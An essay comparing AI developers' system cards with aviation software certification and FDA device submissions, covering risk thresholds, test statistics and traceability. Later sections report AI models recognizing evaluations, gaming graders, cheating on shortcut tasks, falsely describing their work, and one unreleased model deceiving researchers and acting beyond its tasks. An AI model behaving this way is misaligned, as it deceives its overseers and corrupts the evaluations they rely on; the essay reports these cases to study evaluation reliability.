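# Frontier AI system cards compared with certification evidence in aviation and medical devices

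## The three documents and the decisions they support

A system card is a report that an AI developer publishes about a model, usually at release. It describes the model's capabilities, the risks the developer looked for, the safeguards the developer added and the test results. Makers of aircraft software and medical devices also document their safety work, but they do so for a government agency whose permission they generally need before the product goes into service. In aviation, they prepare a certification package, which contains the plans, requirements, tests, reviews and records that show airborne software meets its assurance objectives. For medical devices, they send a premarket submission to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get permission to sell a device. All three documents contain assurance evidence, meaning records produced to justify confidence that a system is safe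 enough for a stated use.

In each case the company that built the product writes the document. The readers are different, and so is what hangs on their reading.

### Aircraft software

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, certifies complete aircraft and engines, including their software, rather than software on its own. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) describes the process. A manufacturer submits a new or modified aircraft type. The FAA, in consultation with the manufacturer, then establishes the "certification basis", the regulations that apply plus any special conditions. The manufacturer proposes a means of compliance, which explains how its development work will satisfy that basis. A company that makes a single piece of equipment can seek a narrower approval, called a technical standard order authorization, for which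 the FAA accepts the same kind of software evidence.

For the software part, applicants typically propose DO-178C, *Software Considerations in Airborne Systems and Equipment Certification*. RTCA, a US standards body, published it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE issues the same text as ED-12C. The first edition appeared in 1982, and revisions followed in 1985 and 1992. According to *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, the committee behind the current edition met from March 2005 to November 2011 and was told to stay compatible with the 1992 text wherever it could, so it updated the text rather than rewriting it.

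The FAA recognizes DO-178C in an advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), as "an acceptable means, but not the only means" of showing compliance with the airworthiness rules. DO-178C is not itself a regulation, so an applicant may propose another means, but an applicant who uses the one in the circular must follow it in all applicable respects.

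Before any of this can start, engineers must determine how dangerous a software failure would be. They do this in the aircraft's safety assessment, which is separate from DO-178C and has its own guidelines. For each function that computers perform on the aircraft, such as flight control or fuel management, they ask what would happen if it were lost, worked incorrectly or activated unintentionally. Loss of the function is often the least serious of these, according to Rushby. The process is iterative. In Rushby's example, designers address the risk of fire in the cargo hold by adding an automatic system to detect and suppress fires, and then must ask how that system could fail and what new hazards it introduces. At some level of detail, engineers stop analyzing the internals of components, including software, for safety. They instead write requirements for each component and demand that it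 be implemented correctly.

The same assessment fixes the software level, a letter from A to E that depends on the worst failure the software could cause or contribute to. Ribeiro, Silva and Aguiar (2023), in *Beyond Tradition*, count the objectives at each level, and how many of them concern verification, meaning the reviews, analyses and tests that check the work:

| Level | Failure condition | Objectives | Verification objectives |
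|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths and loss of the aircraft | 71 | 43 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people aboard | 69 | 41 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or rise in crew workload, possibly with injuries | 62 | 34 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin or slight rise in workload, some discomfort | 26 | 9 |
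| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

An objective is a statement that the developer must show to be true, such as that the software's high-level requirements comply with the requirements for the system it belongs to. DO-178C also lists suggested activities for meeting the objectives, but applicants can substitute others if the regulator agrees. It does not prescribe a style of development either. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote their paper largely to correct the industry's belief that DO-178C rules out agile methods, in which programmers work in short repeated cycles.

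The biggest step in the table is from Level D to Level C. Level D objectives mostly concern whether the high-level requirements properly reflect what the system needs, and whether the finished program meets those requirements and handles abnormal inputs. Level C objectives also cover the software's internals, including the detailed low-level requirements, the architecture and the source code. Level B adds seven objectives. In the breakdown by Holloway and Graydon, three concern compatibility with the computer that will run the software, three concern whether the requirements, architecture and code can be verified, and one is decision coverage, which measures whether the tests have driven every decision point in the code both ways. Level A adds a stricter coverage measure and a check on any machine code the compiler produced that has no counterpart in the source code.

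DO-178C depends heavily on a correct safety assessment. Holloway and Graydon point out that nearly everything in DO-178C is about correctness with respect to requirements, so if the safety engineers missed a hazard when they wrote those requirements, the programmers may faithfully implement the mistake. The software level must also be right. Software that belongs at Level A but is assigned Level D has to meet 26 objectives instead of 71, so critical errors are more likely to go undetected. When programmers introduce a requirement that does not come directly from the system requirements (a "derived" requirement), they must pass it to the safety engineers, who check whether it creates a new danger.

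All this work produces 22 kinds of records, collectively called software life cycle data. Five are plans, covering certification, development, verification, configuration management and quality assurance. Three are standards for requirements, design and code. Four are successive forms of the product itself, namely requirements data, design description, source code, and the executable object code that runs on the aircraft. Verification produces test cases, procedures and results. Trace data link the requirements to the code and the tests. Most of the rest are administrative records, such as problem reports, configuration and quality assurance records, and an index of the tools and equipment the developer used to build the software.

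Very little of this goes to the regulator as a matter of course. eInfochips' *Understanding DO-178C Certification Artifacts and Software Life Cycle Data Items*, a guide from an engineering services company, lists the minimum, which is only three items:

- The Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, in which the developer proposes how it will meet the objectives for the software's level. It comes early, so that the regulator can object before the work is done.
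- The Software Configuration Index, which identifies exactly what makes up the software product.
- The Software Accomplishment Summary, which comes at the end and reports how the work complied with the plan.

The developer keeps everything else and must make it available when the FAA asks. Some of the records also form part of the type design, the approved definition to which every aircraft of the type must conform. At Levels D to A, the type design includes the requirements, the executable code, the configuration index and the accomplishment summary. At Levels C to A, it also includes the design description and the source code.

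The readers are FAA engineers, or people in industry whom the FAA has authorized to act for it. They read samples of the package rather than all of it. The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), an order to its own certification staff, names sampling as the primary means of assessing compliance. A reviewer might pick one system requirement and follow it through the software requirements, the design, the source code and the object code to the test results. The amount of reviewing varies with the software level, the novelty of the design and the applicant's record. The certificate for the aircraft or engine, or the authorization for the piece of equipment, depends on the outcome. An approval covers the software in that product, and a company cannot carry it over to a different aircraft as a general approval.

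### Medical devices

The premarket submission starts from the product's intended use, meaning the stated purpose, users and conditions for which it is approved. Intended use first determines whether the FDA regulates the product at all. A product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or function of the body. The legal test is objective intent, so the FDA can infer intent from the maker's statements, the product's design or the circumstances of its distribution. Congress has excluded some software from the definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists programs for hospital administration, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle and for keeping patient records, along with certain tools that give clinicians recommendations whose basis they can review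 independently.

The FDA sorts devices by risk into Class I (low), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high). All of them must meet general controls, such as registering and reporting adverse events. The class mostly determines whether a maker also needs permission before selling a device, and by which route.

The 510(k) notification is the usual route for moderate-risk devices, and most AI-enabled devices have come to market through it. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, comparing the two on intended use, technological characteristics and performance testing. The older device is the standard, so the maker does not have to prove safety from first principles. De Novo requests are for novel devices of low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for Class III devices and requires clinical evidence.

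How much the maker must write about its software is decided separately from the route. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) sets two levels of documentation. A submission needs the enhanced level if a failure or flaw in the software could create a hazardous situation with a probable risk of death or serious injury to the patient, the user or somebody nearby. Otherwise the basic level is enough. "Probable" excludes only purely hypothetical risks. The maker must judge the risk before taking account of protective measures, so an alarm or automatic shut-off does not bring a dangerous device down to the basic level. The FDA recommends enhanced documentation outright for some products, including devices that screen donated blood for infections, and generally expects it for Class III devices unless the maker explains why it isn't needed.

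There are ten elements in the documentation, and seven of them are the same at both levels. The maker states which level applies and why. It describes the software, and supplies a risk management file, the software requirements, diagrams of the architecture, a history of tested versions, and a list of the defects it knows about and has not fixed, with an assessment of what each one means for safety and effectiveness. The levels part company on the remaining three:

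| Element | Basic | Enhanced |
|---|---|---|
| Software design specification | Stays in the maker's files; the FDA may ask for details | Goes into the submission |
| Development, configuration management and maintenance | Summaries | Summaries, plus the complete configuration management and maintenance plans |
| Testing | A summary of all testing, with the full protocol and report for tests of the whole system | The same, plus protocols and reports for tests of individual units and of their integration |

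For the middle row, the maker can instead declare conformity to IEC 62304, an international standard for medical software. The guidance, like the FAA's circular, is not binding, so a maker can document its software another way if the result satisfies the statutes and regulations.

The submission contains only part of the maker's records. US law requires device makers to run a quality system, a set of procedures for designing, testing, producing and correcting their products. The maker keeps the records of how it designed a device in what the FDA calls the design history file. At the basic level, the maker submits the design specification from that file only if a reviewer asks for it. The FDA warns in its guidance that a file put together long after the work could raise doubts about whether the maker controlled its design process. A revised quality rule, in force since February 2, 2026, incorporates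 the international standard ISO 13485. Some older terms, such as "design controls", are gone, but the underlying duties continue under the standard's clause on design and development.

FDA reviewers read the submission before the device goes on sale and can request more information during the review. They decide whether the maker may market the device for a specific intended use.

### System cards

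The system card has a much shorter history and began as a proposal by researchers. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and eight co-authors presented a conference paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which suggested that anyone releasing a machine learning model should attach a short structured description of it. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, summarizes what belongs on such a card. The card gives basic information about the model, its intended uses, and predictable unintended uses. It reports performance by factors such as the group of people affected and the setting of use. It also describes the training and evaluation data, and ends with ethical considerations and caveats. A companion idea, the datasheet, does the same for a dataset.

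Meta proposed the system card in February 2022 as a step-by-step explanation of how a whole system turns an input into a ranking or a prediction, which the model card did not cover. A product often combines several models with other software, and the same model can serve different purposes in different products. Meta gave the example of an image classifier that might help remove harmful posts in one system and help recommend posts in another.

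OpenAI gave the term "system card" a rather different meaning in March 2023, when it released GPT-4. GPT-4 is a general-purpose model, meaning that its developer offers it for many tasks without listing them in advance. Its system card mainly described dangers and countermeasures. OpenAI explained how more than fifty outside experts had probed the model, what harmful things early versions would do, and how it had changed the model's behavior before launch. In its comments to NTIA, the company argued that such documents should usually cover more than the model, because the effects also depend on usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. In the technical report accompanying the system card, though, OpenAI declined to disclose the model's size, its hardware, or how it had assembled the data and trained the model.

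Each card's author decided what to include, and the early cards differ a good deal. NTIA compares several from 2023. Meta broke down the training data for its LLaMA model by source (67 percent came from one collection of web pages, 4.5 percent from the code-sharing site GitHub), but for LLaMA 2 a few months later it gave only a general description of "publicly available sources". Google published a card for its PaLM 2 model but none for the Bard chatbot that ran on it. The BigScience research project released a short card for its BLOOMZ model and a detailed one for the data.

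The leading developers now publish a card with most major releases. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards, and Google calls its own model cards. The longest run to well over a hundred pages. The cards typically report whether the model could help someone make biological weapons or break into computer networks, how much it can do without supervision, how well it refuses harmful requests, and whether it showed signs of deceiving its testers. Developers began publishing cards voluntarily, but some laws now require parts of a card's contents, and some government purchasing rules mention the cards by name.

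System cards have no single designated reader. The organizations that wrote to NTIA had in mind prospective users, outside experts, and regulators looking for a starting point in an investigation. Companies also read the cards when deciding whether to build on a model. The developer decides to release the model based on its own internal testing and publishes the card after making that decision. No agency reviews the card as an application for permission to sell the model.

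### Public and confidential evidence

Anyone can download a system card. The developer keeps the test logs, transcripts and internal reviews behind it, but may show some of them to governments or outside testers. In 2023, several large developers promised the White House that they would work towards sharing information with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards.

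Most regulated evidence is confidential, because the FAA and the FDA protect source code and design data as trade secrets. A passenger cannot look up the accomplishment summary for the autopilot, but the FAA has it and can also demand the test results, the source code and any other data it needs to confirm that the developer met the objectives. In practice, the FAA reviews only a sample of this data under its staff instructions, although it has the right to see all of it.

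Patients and doctors get slightly more information. The FDA publishes a short summary of the 510(k) submission for many devices, and an appendix to its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, gives an example summary that includes a model card. A model card derived from the 2019 proposal can thus help summarize a regulated file for the public while the full file remains unpublished. NTIA suggests a similar division for AI in general, with some information available to everyone and more sensitive material only to recipients, including the government, who can be trusted to protect it.

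A system card is a published report and a certification package is a private file, so information missing from a card may still exist in the developer's internal records. If a card does not list unresolved defects, outsiders cannot check such a list, but the omission is rather weak evidence that the developer did not keep one. The internal records, which few outsiders ever see, would be a closer counterpart to the certification package. Passengers and patients do not see that package either, but they have an agency with the power to demand it. Someone who has only the card must judge the model from what the developer chose, or was obliged, to publish.

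## What each document claims and when the evidence is enough

A safety claim has four parts: a system, a use, the conditions of that use, and the acceptable risk. "This pump is safe" names only the system. A claim with all four parts is "version 4.2 of this pump, when trained nurses use it to give insulin to adults in hospital, delivers a dangerous overdose less than once in a million infusions". A tester can work out from this claim what to try, how many times, and which result would disprove it. Without the conditions, the tester wouldn't know whether a failure with a flat battery counts.

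### The claims in the three documents

An applicant who follows DO-178C claims that the software performs its intended function, with confidence proportionate to the danger if it fails. The configuration index identifies the system, and the system requirements and aircraft type define its use and operating conditions. The acceptable risk is expressed as a software level, not a number. The evidence is enough when the FAA is satisfied that the applicant has met the objectives for that level.

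In a 510(k) submission, a device maker claims that its device is substantially equivalent to an older one. Any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the new device must be at least as safe and effective as the older one. The new device may therefore carry roughly as much risk as the older one, even if the older one was mediocre.

In a De Novo request or a premarket approval application, the maker claims that there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Under FDA regulations, a device is safe if its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks for its intended use and conditions of use, when it comes with adequate directions and warnings. It is effective if it gives clinically significant results in a significant portion of its intended patients. The regulations set no general numerical threshold for either, but a maker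 can set one for a particular device before its trial.

IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, shows how narrow such a claim can be. When the FDA authorized it in 2018, its intended use was limited to adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and to one named camera model. Before the trial, the maker set minimums of 85 percent for sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the program flags) and 82.5 percent for specificity (the share of other patients it clears). In the trial, which enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the program reached about 87 percent sensitivity and 91 percent specificity. Because the minimums were set in advance, a result of 80 percent on either measure would have been a clear failure.

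An AI developer claims in a system card that a specific model is fit for release under the developer's own policy. The claim covers nearly any use, and the conditions are mostly the developer's usage rules and safeguards. The acceptable risk depends on thresholds the developer set in that policy.

### Inside the GPT-6.2 card

OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* on November 17, 2026, the day it released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The card opens with a safety overview, a section on data and training, and a section on how OpenAI's own staff use the models. It then reports the assessment under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on severe risks. The assessment covers three categories of dangerous capability, and OpenAI separates the tests it used to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold from "additional informational assessments". The card then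 describes the safeguards and the threats they are meant to counter.

The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. The definitions here are from the April 2025 edition, in condensed form, and the ratings are those that EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) lists from the card:

| Category | High | Critical | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Helps people with basic technical training make known weapons | Helps experts create a dangerous new threat, or makes one with no human involved | High |
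| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating them | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Critical |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth a capable mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Automates AI research fully, or makes it about five times as fast as in 2024 | High |

Sol has the same ratings except in self-improvement, where OpenAI put it below High.

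A rating of Critical adds safeguard requirements and doesn't mean that the model failed. Under the 2025 edition, a model that reaches High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's card for an earlier model family, GPT-5.6, uses the same wording, announcing safeguards "to sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The release decision depends on this standard, which is applied at the end of a three-step argument: the model can do this much, the safeguards block most of it, and the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI runs tests for the first two steps. The third is a judgment, with no figure to define "sufficiently".

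*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's descriptions of several inventive tests from the biology section. In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet made them public, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent methods for predicting properties such as enzyme function or protein stability, and graders score accuracy and novelty separately. A company called Sequitur Research had the model plan, in simulation, changes to the DNA of three harmless organisms that stood in for dangerous ones.

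OpenAI calls all three exploratory, which seems right, at least for Bio-Probe. If each of the 21 results were a single right-or-wrong answer and a model got 15 right, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true accuracy would run from about 48 to 89 percent, too wide to distinguish coin-toss guessing from excellent performance.

Some testing is recorded outside the card. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that rarely refused requests about evading biosecurity screening when its outer filters were switched off. OpenAI then supplied a later variant that refused them all.

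Anthropic's wording is a little different. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model from September, the summary contains four main judgments about severe risk:

- The model can help with known chemical and biological weapons (a threshold called CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2). Anthropic's reason is that it differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, and still had several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying for CB-2.
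- It is far from replacing Anthropic's researchers, and internal measures do not show AI causing a sustained doubling in the pace of development.
- The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend, is "low".
- There is no indication that it can develop novel methods of cyberattack, and Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreak, or way around the safeguards.

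The second claim includes a number, so in principle someone with Anthropic's internal data could check it, but "low" is harder to check. Anthropic released the model despite several unflattering results, which it reported in the same summary. In long conversations, the model had become worse at handling requests about surveillance and influence operations. As an agent, it refused malicious security requests at the lowest rate of the models tested.

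### One in a billion

Aviation does have a figure of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which people often contrast with such judgments, but it doesn't apply to software in the way they suppose.

US rules require every catastrophic failure condition in an airliner's systems to be "extremely improbable", which the FAA interprets as about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this limit from a rough calculation. Airliners had historically suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. For new designs to do no worse, all their systems together could cause at most one accident per ten million flight hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failure conditions, and allowed each one a hundredth of that rate.

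The target therefore applies to one way an aircraft system can fail, counting its sensors, wiring, hydraulics, computers and software together. For hardware, engineers can often calculate whether a design meets the target. Parts wear out at known rates, and backups make total failure much less likely. If each of two independent channels fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Software doesn't wear out, and two copies of the same program contain the same mistakes, so they tend to fail together.

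DO-178C sets process objectives and doesn't specify a failure rate for any level, so a safety engineer can't enter "Level A" in a calculation as one failure in a billion hours. The idea is that enough review and testing makes it likely that the program contains no dangerous fault at all. Rushby and Bev Littlewood, a British specialist in software reliability, have worked on expressing this idea in probabilities. If there is one chance in a thousand that a program has a dangerous fault, and a faulty program would fail once in a million hours, the expected rate is one failure in a billion hours. But nobody has measured the chance of a dangerous fault in Level A software, so the calculation explains how the process could be good enough without proving that it is.

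Testing alone can't show that a system fails less than once per billion hours. To show this with 95 percent confidence, a company would need about three billion hours of operation without a failure, or 342,000 years. With a thousand test rigs running day and night, it would take 342 years.

### What 10,000 clean prompts show

The same calculation applies to a language model, with prompts in place of hours. Suppose the model fails on any given prompt with some unknown probability *p*, and *n* independent prompts produce no failures. The chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that remains plausible, set that chance to 5 percent:

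(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 |

A model that produces no failures in a test of 10,000 prompts could still produce 30,000 a day in a service that handles 100 million comparable requests daily. That rate may be acceptable if a failure is a rude answer, but it is far too high if a failure is a working recipe for a pathogen. In that case, the developer has to rely on evidence other than a failure count, such as evidence that the model lacks the knowledge or that a separate filter would catch the answer.

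Even the modest bound requires the prompts to be independent. If a tester made the 10,000 prompts by rewording 100 templates, the effective number of trials may be nearer to 100, and the bound nearer to 3 percent. The grader, often another model, must also detect every failure. If it misses half, the bound doubles. Finally, the prompts must resemble those that people will send. Attackers search for inputs that make the model fail and then reuse them, so a random sample of requests is a poor measure of the risk from deliberate misuse.

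OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to acknowledge that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Intended use and a model for everything

In medicine, the intended use determines which sample a tester should draw. The makers of IDx-DR knew they needed diabetic adults in ordinary clinics. It is hard to write such a specific intended use for a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that before release the models had moved large software systems to new platforms, designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into machine-checkable form. An intended use such as "intellectual work for the public, within the usage policy" would exclude almost nothing,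 and nobody could draw a representative sample of it.

Doctors can and do use medical devices for purposes the FDA never reviewed. A stated intended use doesn't stop them, but it makes clear that the evidence doesn't cover what they are doing. For most uses of a general-purpose AI model, it is unclear whether the evidence applies.

Developers have responded by limiting their claims to specific harms. They list catastrophes and argue that each is unlikely, rather than listing the jobs the model is safe for. This is reasonable for a company worried mainly about pathogens and cyberattacks, because those harms are much the same whichever customer causes them. It is less useful to a hospital or an insurer, which worries about errors in its own work.

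Anthropic's access rules partly substitute for an intended use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, which Anthropic says allow it to offer Fable to everyone. Organizations doing biomedical or security research can apply for Mythos, so for this small group of customers, Anthropic does state who the users are and what they want the model for.

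Another approach is to sample real work. In one section of the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI tries to forecast misbehavior by simulating deployment on traffic from its staff's use of Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI's programmers are not typical of the public, but the rule of three makes more sense for prompts drawn from their work than for invented ones.

The third is to make the claim about the product instead of the model. A company that builds a tool for sorting insurance claims can state who will use the tool and under what conditions, and test it on the company's own paperwork. The model's system card can't replace this work, although it may help the company choose a model.

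### Models that recognize tests

All of this assumes that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. This is normally a safe assumption for an autopilot. A well-known exception from another industry is Volkswagen's engine software, which its engineers wrote to detect emissions tests and clean up the exhaust only during them. Language models have become able to tell tests from real use without engineers writing code for it, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness.

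In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) asked models whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests or real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Recognizing a test may affect how a model behaves. In the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that misbehavior rose moderately in some experiments that suppressed the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness.

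The 2026 evidence is more worrying. OpenAI found that some of the training meant to make o3 and its later models more capable increased metagaming, the company's term for reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen. Metagaming appeared in alignment tests, capability tests, and games.

In one alignment test for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used very hard hacking problems and left a second, illegitimate solution available in the surrounding test software. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried it in most runs. Astra never did, but in about half of the runs it reasoned about how it would be graded. The result is consistent with Astra being a more honest model, but also with it having recognized the trap.

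To measure evaluation awareness for the Mythos 5.2 card, Anthropic had an automated investigator examine the model's internal states in each audit transcript, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that 43 percent of transcripts reached that score, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the results, or in which direction.

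This gap is serious because the 43 percent are probably not a random subset of the transcripts. If they were, discarding them as uninformative would reduce 10,000 clean trials to 5,700 and raise the upper bound only from 3 to about 5 in 10,000. But the scenarios in which a model could do something terrible are also the most contrived, and so presumably the easiest to recognize. If those are the ones discarded, the remaining trials provide little evidence about the failures that matter most. The effect could also go the other way, since a model might behave worse in an obvious test because nothing real is at stake.

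*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small outside experiment that gives some idea of how much a model's behavior can change when it is told it is being tested. The task had a tempting illegitimate shortcut, and a line added to the start of the prompt said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. With that line, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed (57 to 53 percent). A benchmark this easy to recognize would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of about five.

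The work took a couple of days and used one environment, chosen because it was likely to show an effect, and peralice calls it very tentative. In the same post, peralice reports that Fable 5.2 cheated about 10 percent of the time on a wider benchmark, compared with 30 percent for the next best model. When the graders did mark a run as cheating, peralice at first suspected bugs in the graders, because the model's account of its work was so plausible. The account turned out to be false, because the code used different numbers from the ones the model had reported.

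### The bar for GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's threshold has stopped at least one model, and a threshold that never stopped anything would be worth little. On September 28, 2026, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to the *Wall Street Journal*'s account of the internal tests, summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model disregarded instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and took actions beyond the tasks they had given it. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected a large improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly in working without human help.

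The available evidence suggests that the tests influenced this decision, which required a real sacrifice from the developer. That counts against the cynical view that developers write system cards to justify releases they would have made anyway.

It also shows that OpenAI decided what to measure, ran the tests, chose the passing level and applied it. Outsiders don't know how far GPT-6.1 Astra fell short, or whether the passing level was the same on November 17, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Perhaps it was, and seven weeks of work fixed the problem. An aircraft maker also proposes its own means of compliance, but it needs the FAA's agreement and can't lower the standard on its own when a launch date approaches. An AI developer could get part of the same effect by publishing the passing level before it runs the tests, as the maker of IDx-DR fixed its 85 percent passing level before the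 trial.

### Does DO-178C work?

The comparison so far assumes that the aviation process produces safe software. Graydon and Holloway questioned this in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* (2015), a NASA report on a workshop about standards for safety-critical software. They accept that aviation software has an excellent record, but object that little is known about whether the standards are responsible for it. They argue that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and that it is unplanned because nobody is collecting the data needed to judge it.

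A controlled experiment on DO-178C would give many teams the same specification, have half of them follow the standard, and count the dangerous faults that remained. It would be extremely expensive, and faults in good software are rare enough that the result might still be unclear. In one cheaper comparison, Britain's defence ministry had specialists re-examine the software of the C-130J transport aircraft after its developers had followed the previous edition of the standard. *Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learned* (German, 2003) reports that the specialists found remaining errors, a small share of them relevant to safety, and no marked difference between Level A and Level B software. This is slight evidence against the standard's premise that its levels provide different amounts of confidence, though these two levels share nearly all their objectives.

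Defenders of DO-178C usually point to the accident record. Airliners have depended on software for decades, and investigators have attributed very few crashes to it. In the best-known cases, the fault was in the software's requirements. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor. The code met its requirements, but Boeing had underestimated how dangerous the function could be and overestimated how quickly pilots would deal with it. DO-178C leaves those questions to the safety assessment, so the crashes are a failure of certification as a whole more than of the software standard.

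The record is too short to prove that the software meets the target failure rate. If an aircraft type has flown 100 million hours without a catastrophic software failure, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 3 per 100 million hours, a limit 30 times the target. The record also can't separate the effect of the standard from that of other practices. Airlines and manufacturers change designs slowly, install backups, train pilots to take over, and investigate minor incidents as well as crashes, and any of these might account for much of the record.

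Still, the record is good evidence about the whole arrangement. Recalls give the FDA a rougher equivalent for devices. System cards have no comparable record yet, and the pace of releases makes one difficult to build. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra, whereas an aircraft type can fly for decades on software that changes slowly. Each new model starts with almost no history, and how much of its predecessor's history applies to it depends on how similar the two are. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 reacted very differently to a single added line, which suggests that a model may sometimes not be very similar to its predecessor.

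## Traceability from hazard to test

A safety claim about a whole product depends on many smaller facts, and traceability lets a reviewer find the ones that matter. Engineers record links in both directions between each hazard or requirement and the design, code and test that address it.

A reviewer who follows the links forward from a requirement should reach the code that implements it and a test that checks it. If there is no test, nobody has shown that the product meets the requirement. A reviewer who follows the links backward from a piece of code should reach a requirement. If there is none, the code performs a function that nobody asked for and that the safety engineers probably never considered, such as a debugging mode a programmer forgot to remove. According to Zietsman's *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), aviation reviewers treat both faults as findings against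 the applicant, and code without a requirement counts as a fault even if it works perfectly.

Companies keep the links in trace matrices, which are tables that map requirements to code or tests. *From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations* (Ferreira Ribeiro, Zenha-Rela and Silva, 2025) describes them as large spreadsheets that record every item, its location, when it was changed and who was responsible. Companies mostly fill them in by hand at the end of a project, and this slows development more than writing the documents does. The researchers worked with aerospace engineers to build tools that update the matrices whenever a programmer submits a change. This saves labor and produces better evidence, because links recorded during the work are harder to invent than those added afterwards.

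### One requirement in a collision avoidance system

Certification packages are confidential, so detailed public examples are rare. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (Zrelli, Misson and colleagues, 2025) describes the development of software that keeps a drone from hitting other aircraft. The team took the software's functions from a NASA project and aimed for Level B. The work was a research case study; the software was not certified, and the team did not complete the integration phase.

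One of its requirements concerns "cooperative" traffic, meaning aircraft that broadcast their own position:

| Step | Label | Content |
|---|---|---|
| System requirement | SRATS_003 | Detect cooperative traffic at a range of at least 20 nautical miles |
| High-level software requirement | HLR_002 | The same, restated for the software |
| Low-level requirement | LLR_010 | The traffic detection function checks that the detection range for cooperative traffic is at least 20 nautical miles |
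| Code | Traffic detection files | C code, mostly generated from a graphical model, with links to the low-level requirements |
| Test | Part of a set of 44 | All 44 tests passed |

Zrelli and colleagues report only the total number of tests, so a reader can trace this requirement by name as far as LLR_010 but has to trust that a test covers it. An FAA reviewer would ask to see the individual test.

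Most of the chains branch. The project's 19 system requirements became 16 high-level and 37 low-level requirements, and nine of the 37 come from the general requirement to detect traffic.

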